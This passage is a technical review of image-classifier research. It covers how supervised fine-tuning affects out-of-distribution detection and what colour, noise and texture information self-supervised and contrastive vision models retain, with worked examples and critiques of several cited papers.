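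Yang and colleagues rely on Fano's inequality, which links the error rate of a prediction to the information available for it. A low error rate shows that the information is present, but a high one may just mean that the detector used it badly. They acknowledge this and state that their experiments do not directly measure $I(x_d;z)$ or prove that it is zero.

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 detectors on classifiers of tissue slides, surgical videos and brain scans. Their benchmarks separate covariate shifts, such as a different scanner or smoke during surgery, from new classes. They concluded that a detector chosen for its results on natural images is unlikely to be the best choice for medical ones.

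### What fine-tuning changes

The spread between scores is evidence against complete erasure, but it does not show that supervised training is harmless. The comparison between frozen and fine-tuned DINOv2 is better evidence of the effect of training. Fine-tuning made other domains harder to detect, raising the average out-of-domain FPR95 for kNN from 0.9% to 25.4% with the same architecture, starting weights, score and test datasets.

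It also lowered the in-domain FPR95 from 79.7% to 61.9%. The network became better at detecting unfamiliar classes but worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds of image, which is consistent with the theorem.

The Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each direction by its spread, recovered only part of the loss. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, which covers eight of the datasets, its average FPR95 was 1.1% on frozen DINOv2 features and 22.3% after fine-tuning. A linear probe trained to tell slides from other pictures could show how much of the remaining loss is due to information being erased from the features, but both papers tested only detectors that never see labelled examples of the shift.

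The size of the effect varied greatly between datasets. For kNN, the FPR95 rose only from 0.0% to 1.6% on colon tissue, but from 0.0% to 48.7% on butterflies and from 1.7% to 51.2% on yoga poses. Tissue slides are among the narrowest domains in the benchmark, so narrowness alone does not explain the loss. Most of the out-of-domain collections are everyday photographs, which look more like pictures of butterflies and people than like tissue slides.

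The experiment also does not separate the effect of the labels from that of the narrow training data. A network may stop encoding what distinguishes other domains simply because its training data no longer includes them. To test this, an experimenter could continue DINOv2's original training on the same pictures, without labels, and measure whether detection gets worse by the same amount.

### Adding a second network

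Yang and colleagues propose a remedy called domain filtering. Their detector first measures a new picture's kNN distance to the training pictures in frozen DINOv2 features. It rejects the picture if this distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the training distances, and otherwise passes it to an ordinary detector on the supervised network.

With kNN as the second detector, the filter reduced the ResNet-50's average out-of-domain FPR95 from 25.8% to 2.5% and left the in-domain figure almost unchanged. Out-of-domain detection improved in all five repetitions for every dataset and type of network. However, the filter's threshold also rejects about 1% of normal pictures.

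It worked poorly on the rock dataset, where the FPR95 fell only from 61.8% to 52.5%. That dataset includes close-ups of minerals, rock formations and a kitchen with a marble countertop. Such outliers raised the distance threshold to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue. Setting the threshold at the 98th percentile reduced the FPR95 to 27.9%.

The filter's success shows that DINOv2's features separate the domains well. Yang and colleagues treat it as strong evidence for their theory, but the filter gets its information from a second network, so its success does not show what the first network has lost.

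### The geometric version

*Beyond the Class Subspace* replaces the claim about information with one about geometry. It argues that training on a single domain concentrates the features in the class subspace and suppresses the directions that would respond to a change of domain, an effect it calls domain-sensitivity collapse. Neural collapse is the extreme case, but features can lose most of their variation outside the class subspace without reaching that extreme.

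They measure this concentration by the effective rank. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction, the effective rank is

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Ten directions with equal variance have an effective rank of 10. If one direction has 90% of the variance and the other nine share the rest equally, the effective rank is 1.7.

The paper also suggests why training would suppress a feature that never varies, the step missing from the earlier theorem. In its simplified linear network, the label depends on one direction of the input, and weight decay penalises all the weights. If the input never varies along some other direction, the weights on that direction don't lower the loss, so they are zero in the best solution. A later shift along that direction is then genuinely erased, because it leaves the features unchanged.

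The argument is weaker for nuisances that vary in training. If the same noise affects two directions, a network can subtract one from the other to get a cleaner signal, so keeping both is useful. Deep networks also have no separate weights for the domain. A filter that detects the edges of cells will also respond to the strokes of a digit.

### The distance-failure theorem

The paper's main theorem concerns the kNN distance and makes three assumptions:

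- The features of normal pictures have little energy (mean squared length) in the residual subspace, at most τ².
- The features of OOD pictures have similarly little energy there.
- Within the class subspace, OOD pictures look almost like normal ones, apart from a discrepancy ε.

Let $W_1$ be the average amount by which the distances of normal pictures would have to change to match the distribution for OOD pictures. The theorem states that

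$$W_1 \le L_k\,\varepsilon + 4L_k\,\tau^2$$

where $L_k$ is at most 1. If ε and τ are both small, the two groups get similar scores.

The second term is incorrect as stated. Suppose collapse is complete, so that every normal picture has a kNN distance of 0, and OOD pictures lie 0.1 from a class mean in the residual subspace. Then ε is 0 and τ is 0.1. The formula allows a difference of at most 0.04, but the actual difference is 0.1. The first step of the paper's proof gives a term proportional to τ rather than τ². With that correction, the scores still become similar as τ shrinks.

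However, similar scores can still be easy to separate. In the same example, every normal picture scores 0 and every OOD picture scores 0.1, so a threshold of 0.05 separates them perfectly. A detector fails only if the difference is small compared with the variation among normal pictures' scores, and the theorem places no lower limit on that variation.

The paper makes a similar argument for the Mahalanobis distance. Software often adds a small constant λ to each variance to keep the calculation stable, which limits how much the residual subspace can contribute to the squared distance. A residual offset of 0.1 can contribute at most 1 if λ is 0.01, but up to 100 if λ is 0.0001. Whether the signal disappears therefore depends on a detector setting as well as on the features. The paper says that another scoring rule might recover the signal.

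### Checking the conditions

The second assumption is the crucial one, because normal pictures can be tightly confined to the class subspace while OOD pictures are not. A test on ResNet-50 networks compared the average residual energy of the two groups. In the six of eight datasets that showed severe collapse, OOD pictures had more residual energy than normal ones in 28 of 30 splits. In the other two datasets, rocks and garbage, they had more in all ten splits.

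Some trace of the shift therefore usually remained outside the class subspace, which fits swamping better than erasure. But the paper reports only which group had more energy, not how much more, so the excess could be small enough to be compatible with the theorem's assumption or large enough to contradict it.

If collapse causes detection to fail, the datasets with the strongest collapse should have the worst detection. The table compares collapse and detection for the ResNet-50, which has 2,048 penultimate features. The last two columns give the out-of-domain FPR95.

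| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank | Variance within classes | Mahalanobis | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 0.9% | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 2.0% | 52.2% | 62.8% |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 2.8% | 6.3% | 14.9% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 6.5% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 7.2% | 3.7% | 31.5% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 65.1% | 30.2% | 33.9% |
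| Garbage | 6 | 79.0 | 77.2% | 14.5% | 31.8% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 89.5% | 46.5% | 60.4% |

The prediction does not hold across datasets. The rock network collapsed least but had the second-worst detection with both scores, while the severely collapsed kidney network had the best result with the Mahalanobis distance. Classification accuracy may matter more, since the two networks with the worst detection were also the least accurate, at 53% for food and 67% for rocks.

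The paper attributes the weaker collapse on rocks and garbage to the variety of pictures within each class. The rock network may also have collapsed less because it had fewer weight updates in which to do so. All the networks trained for 300 epochs, but the rock dataset has only 1,245 training pictures and the colon dataset has 46,650. With 256 pictures per step, the rock network made roughly 1,500 updates and the colon network about 55,000.

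### Training with a teacher

The authors also tried to prevent collapse during training, using frozen DINOv2 as a teacher. They take the teacher's features for each training picture and remove the directions spanned by its class means. What remains describes how pictures of the same class differ, for example in style or lighting. The classifier, called the student, has to predict the direction of this remainder while it learns the labels:

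$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

Here θ is the angle between the student's prediction and the teacher's remainder, and λ, now a training weight, is 1 in the main experiments. The teacher and the part of the student that makes this prediction are discarded after training, so the finished classifier needs only its usual amount of computation.

For the ResNet-50, the average out-of-domain FPR95 fell from 35.0% to 22.7% with kNN and from 52.7% to 41.7% with the energy score. With the Mahalanobis distance, it fell from 25.6% to 13.9% according to the paper's summary, but averaging the results for individual datasets gives a drop from 22.5% to 15.6%. In-domain detection also improved, with FPR95 falling from 70.1% to 59.1% for the Mahalanobis distance. The teacher alone had an FPR95 of 1.1% on other domains but 81.2% on held-out classes.

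The effective rank usually rose too. On colon tissue, for instance, it rose from 5.2 to 12.1, and the Mahalanobis FPR95 dropped from 12.7% to 0.7%. On garbage, the average rank fell from 79.0 to 64.9 and the Mahalanobis FPR95 rose from 14.5% to 17.9%. This pattern supports a link between rank and detection, but the teacher also adds knowledge from a much more varied set of images. The student's accuracy on rocks rose by almost eight percentage points, so the teacher improved more than the student's sensitivity to the domain. A fairer test of the geometric account would raise the effective rank by the same amount without a teacher.

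When the student was itself a DINOv2 network, the kNN figure fell only from 31.9% to 30.0%. The Mahalanobis FPR95 was 1.1% for the teacher, 22.3% for the student after ordinary fine-tuning, and 21.5% with the teacher's help. The student therefore had plenty to recover, which counts against the paper's suggestion that the teacher had little to add because both networks started from the same weights.

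## What self-supervised and contrastive training keeps

Self-supervised training replaces human labels with a task made from the images, which can require a network to represent properties that a classifier does not need. Frozen features from DINOv2, a self-supervised network, separated tissue slides from other kinds of image almost perfectly, and fine-tuning on class labels removed part of that ability. But the properties a network represents depend on the task, and some self-supervised networks preserve colour less well than an ordinary classifier does.

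### Matching two views of a picture

Contrastive learning works with pairs of views. The training software makes two altered copies of each of K pictures, usually by cropping them at random, flipping them and changing their colours. The network turns the two copies of picture i into feature vectors $z_i$ and $z_i'$. InfoNCE, a popular contrastive loss, is then

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s(z_i,\,z_i')/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s(z_i,\,z_j')/\tau}}$$

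Here s is a measure of similarity, usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The formula is the cross-entropy of a classifier that finds the partner of $z_i$ among K candidates. With K = 256, a network that gives every picture the same features has a loss of ln 256, or about 5.5. If the partner's similarity to $z_i$ is 0.9, that of each of the other 255 candidates is 0.1, and τ is 0.1, the loss is about 0.08.

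A feature helps lower the contrastive loss only if it stays the same across both views of a picture (the numerator) and differs between pictures (the denominator).

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Superfluous Information in Contrastive Representation Learning*, express the first requirement in terms of mutual information. If v₁ and v₂ are the two views and z₁ is the representation of the first, then

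$$I(v_1;z_1) = I(v_2;z_1) + I(v_1;z_1|v_2)$$

The first term on the right is the information that z₁ shares with the other view. They call the second term superfluous because it describes only the first view. As in the information bottleneck account, the ideal representation is sufficient and minimal, but here the second view replaces the label. A property that both views share is therefore not superfluous, even if it is useless for naming the object.

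### Recoloured views and noisy crops

Strong independent recolouring makes colour nearly useless for matching two views of the same picture. Suppose the average colour warmth of pictures has a standard deviation of 2, and recolouring adds an independent random change to each view. If the changes have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the warmth of the two views is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and the views share 0.74 bits of information about warmth. If the changes have a standard deviation of 6, the correlation drops to 0.1 and the views share less than 0.01 bits.

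Contrastive training also penalises keeping colour, because colour can make partners less similar. Suppose the shared part of a feature vector has length 1 and a colour part of length 0.5 points in one of two opposite directions, chosen at random for each view. The cosine similarity of partners is then 1 when the directions agree and 0.6 when they differ. Cross-entropy training doesn't penalise colour in this way, because a linear classifier can give the colour direction zero weight.

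Sensor noise gives individual pixels different values in crops that do not overlap, but the noise level is the same in both crops. If half of the 256 pictures are noisy, features that record only whether a picture is noisy narrow the candidates to 128 and lower the loss from 5.5 to about 4.9. That information alone does not lower the loss of a classifier whose labels are independent of the noise.

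The stain on a tissue slide also stays useful if the views differ only in their crops, though strong recolouring would remove its colour. Resizing the crops usually removes only part of the information about magnification. If the software enlarges each crop by a random factor between 1 and 3, a slide at 10× magnification appears at 10× to 30× and one at 40× appears at 40× to 120×, so their ranges don't overlap. A slide at 15× would often be confused with the one at 10×.

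Contrastive training may not learn a property even when both views share it. Eight bits are enough to identify one picture among 256, and once other features supply them, adding the noise level barely lowers the loss. In *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging*, Farndale, Henderson and colleagues (2025) studied microscope images of tissue with a separate channel for each protein. A SimCLR network, which uses InfoNCE, supported 89.7% accuracy on broad cell types but only 55.4% on types of T cell, a subtler distinction, even though both views contained the information needed to make it. When they tied a separate part of the features to each component of the image during training, accuracy on T cells rose to 84.7%, while accuracy on broad types hardly changed.

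### Separating content from style

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, turned the argument about shared properties into a theorem. They call whatever the alterations never change content, c, and whatever they may change style, s. Their main result concerns a network g that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde{x})\|^2 - H(g(x))$$

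where x is a picture, x̃ is its altered copy and H is the entropy of the network's output. The first term makes the two outputs agree, and the second spreads the outputs of different pictures as widely as possible. InfoNCE approximates this objective when each picture has many others to compare with.

The theorem assumes that:

- a smooth, invertible process generates each picture from c and s;
- the distribution of c and s is smooth and leaves no region of combinations empty;
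- every style variable changes in some of the alterations, over a continuous range around its old value;
- the network has exactly as many outputs as there are content variables.

At the minimum, the output is then an invertible function of the content c alone, so it keeps all of the content and none of the style. If the output varied with style, the two views would sometimes disagree, and if it dropped part of the content, its entropy would be lower than it could be. The content may still be entangled in the output, because an invertible function can be strongly nonlinear.

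The alterations used to create the two views determine what counts as content. A noise level that both views share is content in this sense, and a dog's breed would be style if the alterations could change it.

In a test with five content and five style variables, nonlinear decoders explained at least 98% of the variance in content. They explained only 6% of the variance in style when all the variables were independent, but 80% when style depended on content. The 80% is compatible with the theorem, since a decoder can then predict much of the style from the content alone. For the same reason, a successful probe for noise or colour does not prove that a layer represents that property separately from the objects in the picture.

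von Kügelgen and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 encoders with eight outputs on computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object. The table shows how well decoders recovered four properties. The figures for object class are accuracies, with chance at 0.14, and the others are shares of variance explained.

| Alterations | Object class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
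| Recolouring only | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops only | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops only | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and recolouring | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

When trained with small crops alone, the network recorded the background hue perfectly and learned nothing about the class. The hue is the same in every crop of a picture and identifies the picture well, so the network could match crops with little information about the object. Recolouring the crops removed this shortcut, and the class could then be read perfectly from the network's features. The colour distortions that make contrastive features good for recognising objects therefore also remove colour information from them.

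The requirement on the number of outputs matters in practice. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave a network more outputs than there were content variables, it used the extra outputs to encode some style, because this increases the entropy. A layer with 2,048 features may have many more features than there are content variables, so it could encode style too.

### Signals that change between views

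The theorem requires the shared part to be exactly the same in both views. In a video, however, an object moves a little from one frame to the next, and part of the movement is random. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance*, extended the analysis to such cases. Their network predicts the features of one observation from a context, such as earlier frames. For predictions with normally distributed errors, training maximises the average of

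$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|z-\mu(z_c)\|^2$$

plus the entropy of z. Here z is the representation of the current observation, μ(z_c) is the prediction from the context and σ is the assumed size of the errors.

They make five assumptions. Once the signal is known, the nuisance must reveal nothing more about the context. The true signal and the learned model must both follow distributions from the exponential family, which includes the normal distribution. Training must reach an optimum that matches the distributions exactly and keeps all the predictable information. The contexts must vary enough to affect every part of the signal, and the signal must vary in all its dimensions in every context. In the normal case, the result is

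$$s = Az + b$$

for some matrix A and vector b, where s now stands for the signal. A linear probe could therefore read the signal perfectly, which the earlier theorem did not guarantee. The optimum is the most demanding assumption, because real training may never reach it.

Under this definition, the sensor noise at each pixel is a nuisance because it changes unpredictably from frame to frame, but a camera's noise level is part of the signal because it persists.

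The theorem doesn't require the network to discard nuisances either. If z has more dimensions than the signal, the signal occupies a linear subspace and the remaining directions can hold only nuisance information. Mikulasch and Zenke tested this on pairs of computer-generated pictures in which the lighting and background were correlated but the object's position varied almost freely. In three of four versions of the training method, a linear readout explained at least 94% of the variance in each signal variable. These versions also retained 38% to 64% of the variance in one coordinate of the object's position. The fourth retained none of it but recovered only 57% of the variance in the spotlight's hue. The versions differed only in how they estimated entropy, so that choice affected which nuisances survived.

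### Objectives without contrasting pairs

*To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023) divides self-supervised methods into those that compare representations and those that reconstruct or predict the input. Methods that compare representations can ignore unpredictable low-level detail, while those that predict pixels are penalised for every pixel they get wrong.

| Objective | Task | Low-level information that helps |
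|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Find the other view of the same picture | Properties that both views share and that differ between pictures |
| Self-distillation | Match a teacher network's output for another view | Properties that affect the teacher's output and are visible in both views |
| Masked reconstruction | Fill in hidden parts of a picture | Colour, lighting and texture that continue from the visible parts |
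| Next-pixel prediction | Predict each pixel from the ones before it | Local colour and texture, and how much pixels vary |

In self-distillation, the teacher is typically a slowly updated average of the network being trained. No term in the loss directly requires different pictures to have different features, so these methods need other safeguards against giving every picture the same output. Von Kügelgen and colleagues left open whether some of these safeguards amount to maximising entropy, so their theorem may not apply to self-distillation. DINOv2 combines self-distillation with a task in which the network predicts the teacher's features for hidden patches.

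A network can predict pixels without retaining random noise. Under squared error, the best prediction for a noisy pixel is its average value. But if the network assigns a probability to each possible value, it also needs to represent how noisy the image is. For example, if the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 and the network uses 1, its average loss is 0.81 higher per pixel value than with the correct figure.

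Mikulasch and Zenke compared feature prediction with image reconstruction in a simulation of a hopping robot whose colours and background changed at random. Networks that predicted features learned the robot's physical state. When the same networks also had to reconstruct the images, their features encoded some of the random changes, and a decoder could no longer recover the state from them. The decoder was simple, however, and reconstruction might have done less harm with a better model of the random changes.

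### Nearest neighbours in four models

*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) compared four large models. Two were classifiers trained on ImageNet, a vision transformer (ViT) and the convolutional network ConvNeXt. The other two were DINOv2 and iGPT, a transformer trained to predict the next pixel.

They measured three properties of 2,000 pictures: the share of pixels that lie on edges, the balance of red and blue, and the variation in local contrast, which they used as a measure of texture. For each property, they took the 100 pictures with the highest values, the 100 with the lowest and 100 from the middle. Some pictures belonged to more than one of these nine groups. For each picture, they found the ten nearest neighbours in a layer's features and counted how many shared at least one of its groups. Random neighbours would share a group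 15.2% of the time.

In the early layers of all four models, more than 48% of neighbours matched. In the late layer, which was always the penultimate one, the share fell significantly in the two classifiers but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. In iGPT it rose to 51% in the middle layers before declining slightly. For an image of a dog on a lawn, the late-layer neighbours in DINOv2 and iGPT were all outdoor scenes, mostly with green grass, while those in ConvNeXt also included dogs with logs and on wooden floors.

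Colour, edges and texture contributed unequally. Colour had a strong influence in every model, most of all in iGPT. Edges and texture initially had far less influence in iGPT than in the other models, and only slightly more than in the two classifiers by the late layers. In DINOv2, each property's share stayed within 5% of its initial value until the late layers.

Preserving low-level structure didn't require giving up meaning. Mahaut and Baroni also measured how often neighbouring images shared human-assigned labels. This overlap grew towards the last layers in DINOv2 and the classifiers, but in iGPT it was low throughout and highest in the middle. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) also reports that image transformers trained to predict the next element compress their features most at middle depth. The last layers of such a model have to convert features back into pixels,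 so its penultimate layer serves a different purpose from a classifier's.

Mahaut and Baroni's results are evidence that class differences outweigh low-level differences in the distances between representations. They conclude that the classifiers discard low-level information, but the results don't establish this. If the classes move far apart, an image's nearest neighbours will share its class and often differ from it in colour, even when a linear probe could still recover colour perfectly.

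The properties also correlate with image content. Grass is green and tends to surround dogs, so a model that represents backgrounds will return neighbours with similar colours even if it doesn't track colour itself. Recolouring the same pictures or adding noise to them would show whether the model tracks these properties or only the content that correlates with them.

A second test in the same study asked how well the neighbours in one layer, A, predict those in another, B. Let N be the number of pictures. For each picture, Mahaut and Baroni took its nearest neighbour in A and found that neighbour's rank r among the neighbours in B:

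$$\Delta(A \to B) \approx \frac{2}{N}\,\langle r \rangle$$

A value near 0 means A predicts B almost perfectly, and 1 means A doesn't predict B at all. With 10,000 pictures, an average rank of 2,000 gives 0.4. The value was 0.4 or lower when predicting the ViT's layers from DINOv2's late layer, and about 0.6 in the opposite direction. This fits the idea that DINOv2 holds extra information, some of it low-level. But for ConvNeXt the value was about 0.5 in both directions, even though ConvNeXt, like the ViT, had lost its low-level structure.

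The low-level comparison also does not separate the effect of the training objective from the effects of model size and training data. DINOv2 has 1,136 million weights, compared with 304 million for the ViT and 350 million for ConvNeXt. It also has the widest layers of the four models and learned from a different set of images. Mahaut and Baroni acknowledge that the extra width may let DINOv2 keep more information. They examined smaller models and a ConvNeXt trained by self-distillation, but for these they tested only how well layers predict each other.

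### Fine and coarse detail in CLIP and DINOv2

Self-supervised models can also lose low-level information towards the output. Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, converted 10,000 ImageNet pictures to greyscale, split each into waves with a Fourier transform, and grouped the waves into 12 bands from coarse to fine detail. They then measured how well linear probes could predict each band's share of the total energy. Blur lowers the share of the fine bands and noise usually raises it, so these targets are closely related to the low-level changes discussed here.

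The table gives the correlation between predicted and true shares, averaged over the bands.

| Model | First stage | Middle layer | Last layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large | 0.331 | 0.714 | 0.520 | 0.518 |
| CLIP, base | 0.260 | 0.761 | 0.568 | 0.562 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.375 | 0.754 | 0.595 | 0.508 |

Kitessa and Zhao averaged the output of the first stage's linear filters over all patches, so positive and negative responses cancelled, as they would in the eight-pixel row without a rectifier. The low values at that stage therefore do not mean that the individual patches lacked the information. The drop from the middle to the last layer is more relevant. It was 27% for the large CLIP model and 21% for DINOv2, so self-supervised training does not prevent late layers from making this information harder to read.

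The last step differs between the models. CLIP multiplies its features by a learned matrix to place them in the same space as captions. This changed the correlations no more than a random matrix of the same shape would, so the loss came from having fewer dimensions. The figures for DINOv2's middle and last layers come from an average over patches, but its output is a summary vector called the class token. The last-layer average and the class token both have 768 features and come from the same depth, so the drop from 0.595 to 0.508 comes from pooling. A detector that uses the class token may therefore miss information that the average over patches contains.

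In CLIP, the second view in the multi-view argument is a caption. Captions rarely mention noise or blur, so training does little to reward representing either. Farndale and colleagues make the same point about image content that a caption leaves out. Yet a correlation above 0.5 remained at CLIP's output. This may be partly because captions describe a picture's content, which predicts its detail. For example, captions mention forests and skies, and a forest has more fine texture than a clear sky.

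Kitessa and Zhao did not test a classifier trained on labels, so their results cannot show whether classifiers lose more. The decline in DINOv2 is compatible with its stable neighbourhoods in Mahaut and Baroni's test, because the two studies used very different sizes of the model, and linear probes and nearest neighbours measure different things.

### Contrastive features that lose colour

*How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020), an older benchmark, compares 13 self-supervised networks with one classifier trained on labels. This comparison favours the classifier on colour, and it is better matched because all 14 networks are ResNet-50s trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet pictures.

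Researchers tested what the features retained by searching for a picture that would produce the same features as the original. If the features ignore colour, many differently coloured pictures match equally well, and the reconstruction is likely to have the wrong colours. The classifier's reconstructions had noticeably cleaner colours and looked more like the originals, most clearly in the red and blue channels.

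Ericsson and colleagues suspect that the strong colour distortions in self-supervised training are the cause. They could not test this, because the networks also differed in their augmentations, losses and training time. But the multi-view argument predicts this result, and von Kügelgen and colleagues' controlled experiment with recoloured pictures supports the same cause. A classifier could also learn to ignore colour if its training pictures were recoloured as strongly.

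The self-supervised networks kept other information better. Linear classifiers trained on the frozen features recognised types of texture with 78.6% accuracy for the best self-supervised network and 72.2% for the supervised one. For aircraft models, the figures were 54.5% and 43.6%. The two kinds of training therefore can't be ranked by how much low-level information they keep in general, because in this benchmark training with labels preserved colour better, while the best self-supervised methods were more useful for texture and fine differences in shape.

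### What the projection head absorbs

Most contrastive networks have a projection head, a small network g added after the main network, or encoder. The encoder computes features h, the head turns them into z = g(h), and the loss applies only to z. After training, users normally discard the head and keep h.

This arrangement allows the encoder to keep properties that the loss penalises. Suppose h records both shape and colour, and the head passes on only shape. The two views then have the same z however much their colours differ, so the loss no longer pushes the encoder to remove colour. The theorems about content and style apply to z and do not guarantee anything about h.

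There is some indirect evidence that networks use this freedom. Skean and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Bordes and colleagues that discarding certain layers of self-supervised encoders improved accuracy on later tasks. The supervised network that Harun and colleagues split into an encoder and a projector fits this pattern, since the encoder collapsed less.

But the encoder becomes partly invariant too. Ericsson and colleagues tested encoder features with any head removed, and those features had still lost colour information. A head has limited capacity, and gradients from the training loss pass through it to the encoder. Measuring the same nuisance in h and in z, at several strengths of recolouring, would show how much information is lost in the encoder and how much in the head.

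### Contrastive training with labels

In supervised contrastive learning, every other picture with the same label counts as a partner. If P is the set of partners of picture i, its loss is

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log\frac{e^{s(z_i,z_p)/\tau}}{\sum_{a\ne i}e^{s(z_i,z_a)/\tau}}$$

The argument about noise reverses when partners are photographs of different cars instead of two crops of one photograph. Two crops have the same noise level, but two separate photographs usually don't. If noise is independent of the label, the noise level of one car photograph doesn't help predict that of its partner, so any trace of the noise level in z lowers the similarity of partners.

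A small case shows where this leads. Take two classes of four pictures each. If all pairs within a class have cosine similarity w, and all pairs from different classes have similarity b, the loss for each picture is

$$\ln\left(3 + 4e^{-(w-b)/\tau}\right)$$

The loss falls as the gap between w and b grows. The gap reaches its maximum of 2 only when all pictures of each class lie at a single point and the two points are opposite. This is neural collapse for two classes, reached without a final classifier or cross-entropy. With τ = 0.5, the loss is 1.15 when w = 0.8 and b = −0.8, and 1.12 after complete collapse.

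Knowing that a network was trained contrastively therefore does little to help predict whether it keeps low-level information. In Yang and colleagues' tests on narrow domains, the ResNet-50 trained with supervised contrastive learning was worse at detecting images from outside those domains than the one trained with cross-entropy. A projection head can protect the encoder from some of the collapse, as it can in self-supervised training.

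### Comparisons on matched networks

Other studies compare networks under more closely matched conditions than Mahaut and Baroni did, but they measure information about objects. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares DINOv2 with a supervised ViT of the same architecture on the same test pictures. For 11 of 12 broad categories, such as cats or musical instruments, the supervised network had more individual features that separated the category from the rest with an AUROC above 0.70. Training with labels made individual features more specific to classes, but this result does not show what happened to information about colour or noise.

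*Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks* (2025) compares how well a self-supervised network (SimCLR) and a supervised one tell new categories apart from a few examples. The self-supervised network did better in the shallower layers, but the two were about equally accurate at their best layers. The training objective can therefore affect how early a network organises its features by category, even when the best accuracy is similar.

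Detection scores don't clearly support a general advantage for self-supervision either. When Meza De la Jara and colleagues added intermediate layers to the final one, detection improved moderately in two self-supervised transformers and hardly changed in supervised ones. If only the supervised networks had lost useful information by the last layer, adding earlier layers should have helped them most. But the test is weak because it reused the final classifier or projection at every layer.

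Fine-tuning DINOv2 did not isolate the effect of the training objective, because it both introduced labels and narrowed the set of pictures. A better experiment would train one architecture on the same pictures with cross-entropy, supervised contrastive and self-supervised contrastive losses, each with and without recolouring. It would then add controlled amounts of noise, blur and colour change to new pictures and compare probes with distance scores at the penultimate layer. If the multi-view argument is right, recolouring should reduce the response to colour under all three losses, while the noise level should remain easiest to detect in the self-supervised networks.
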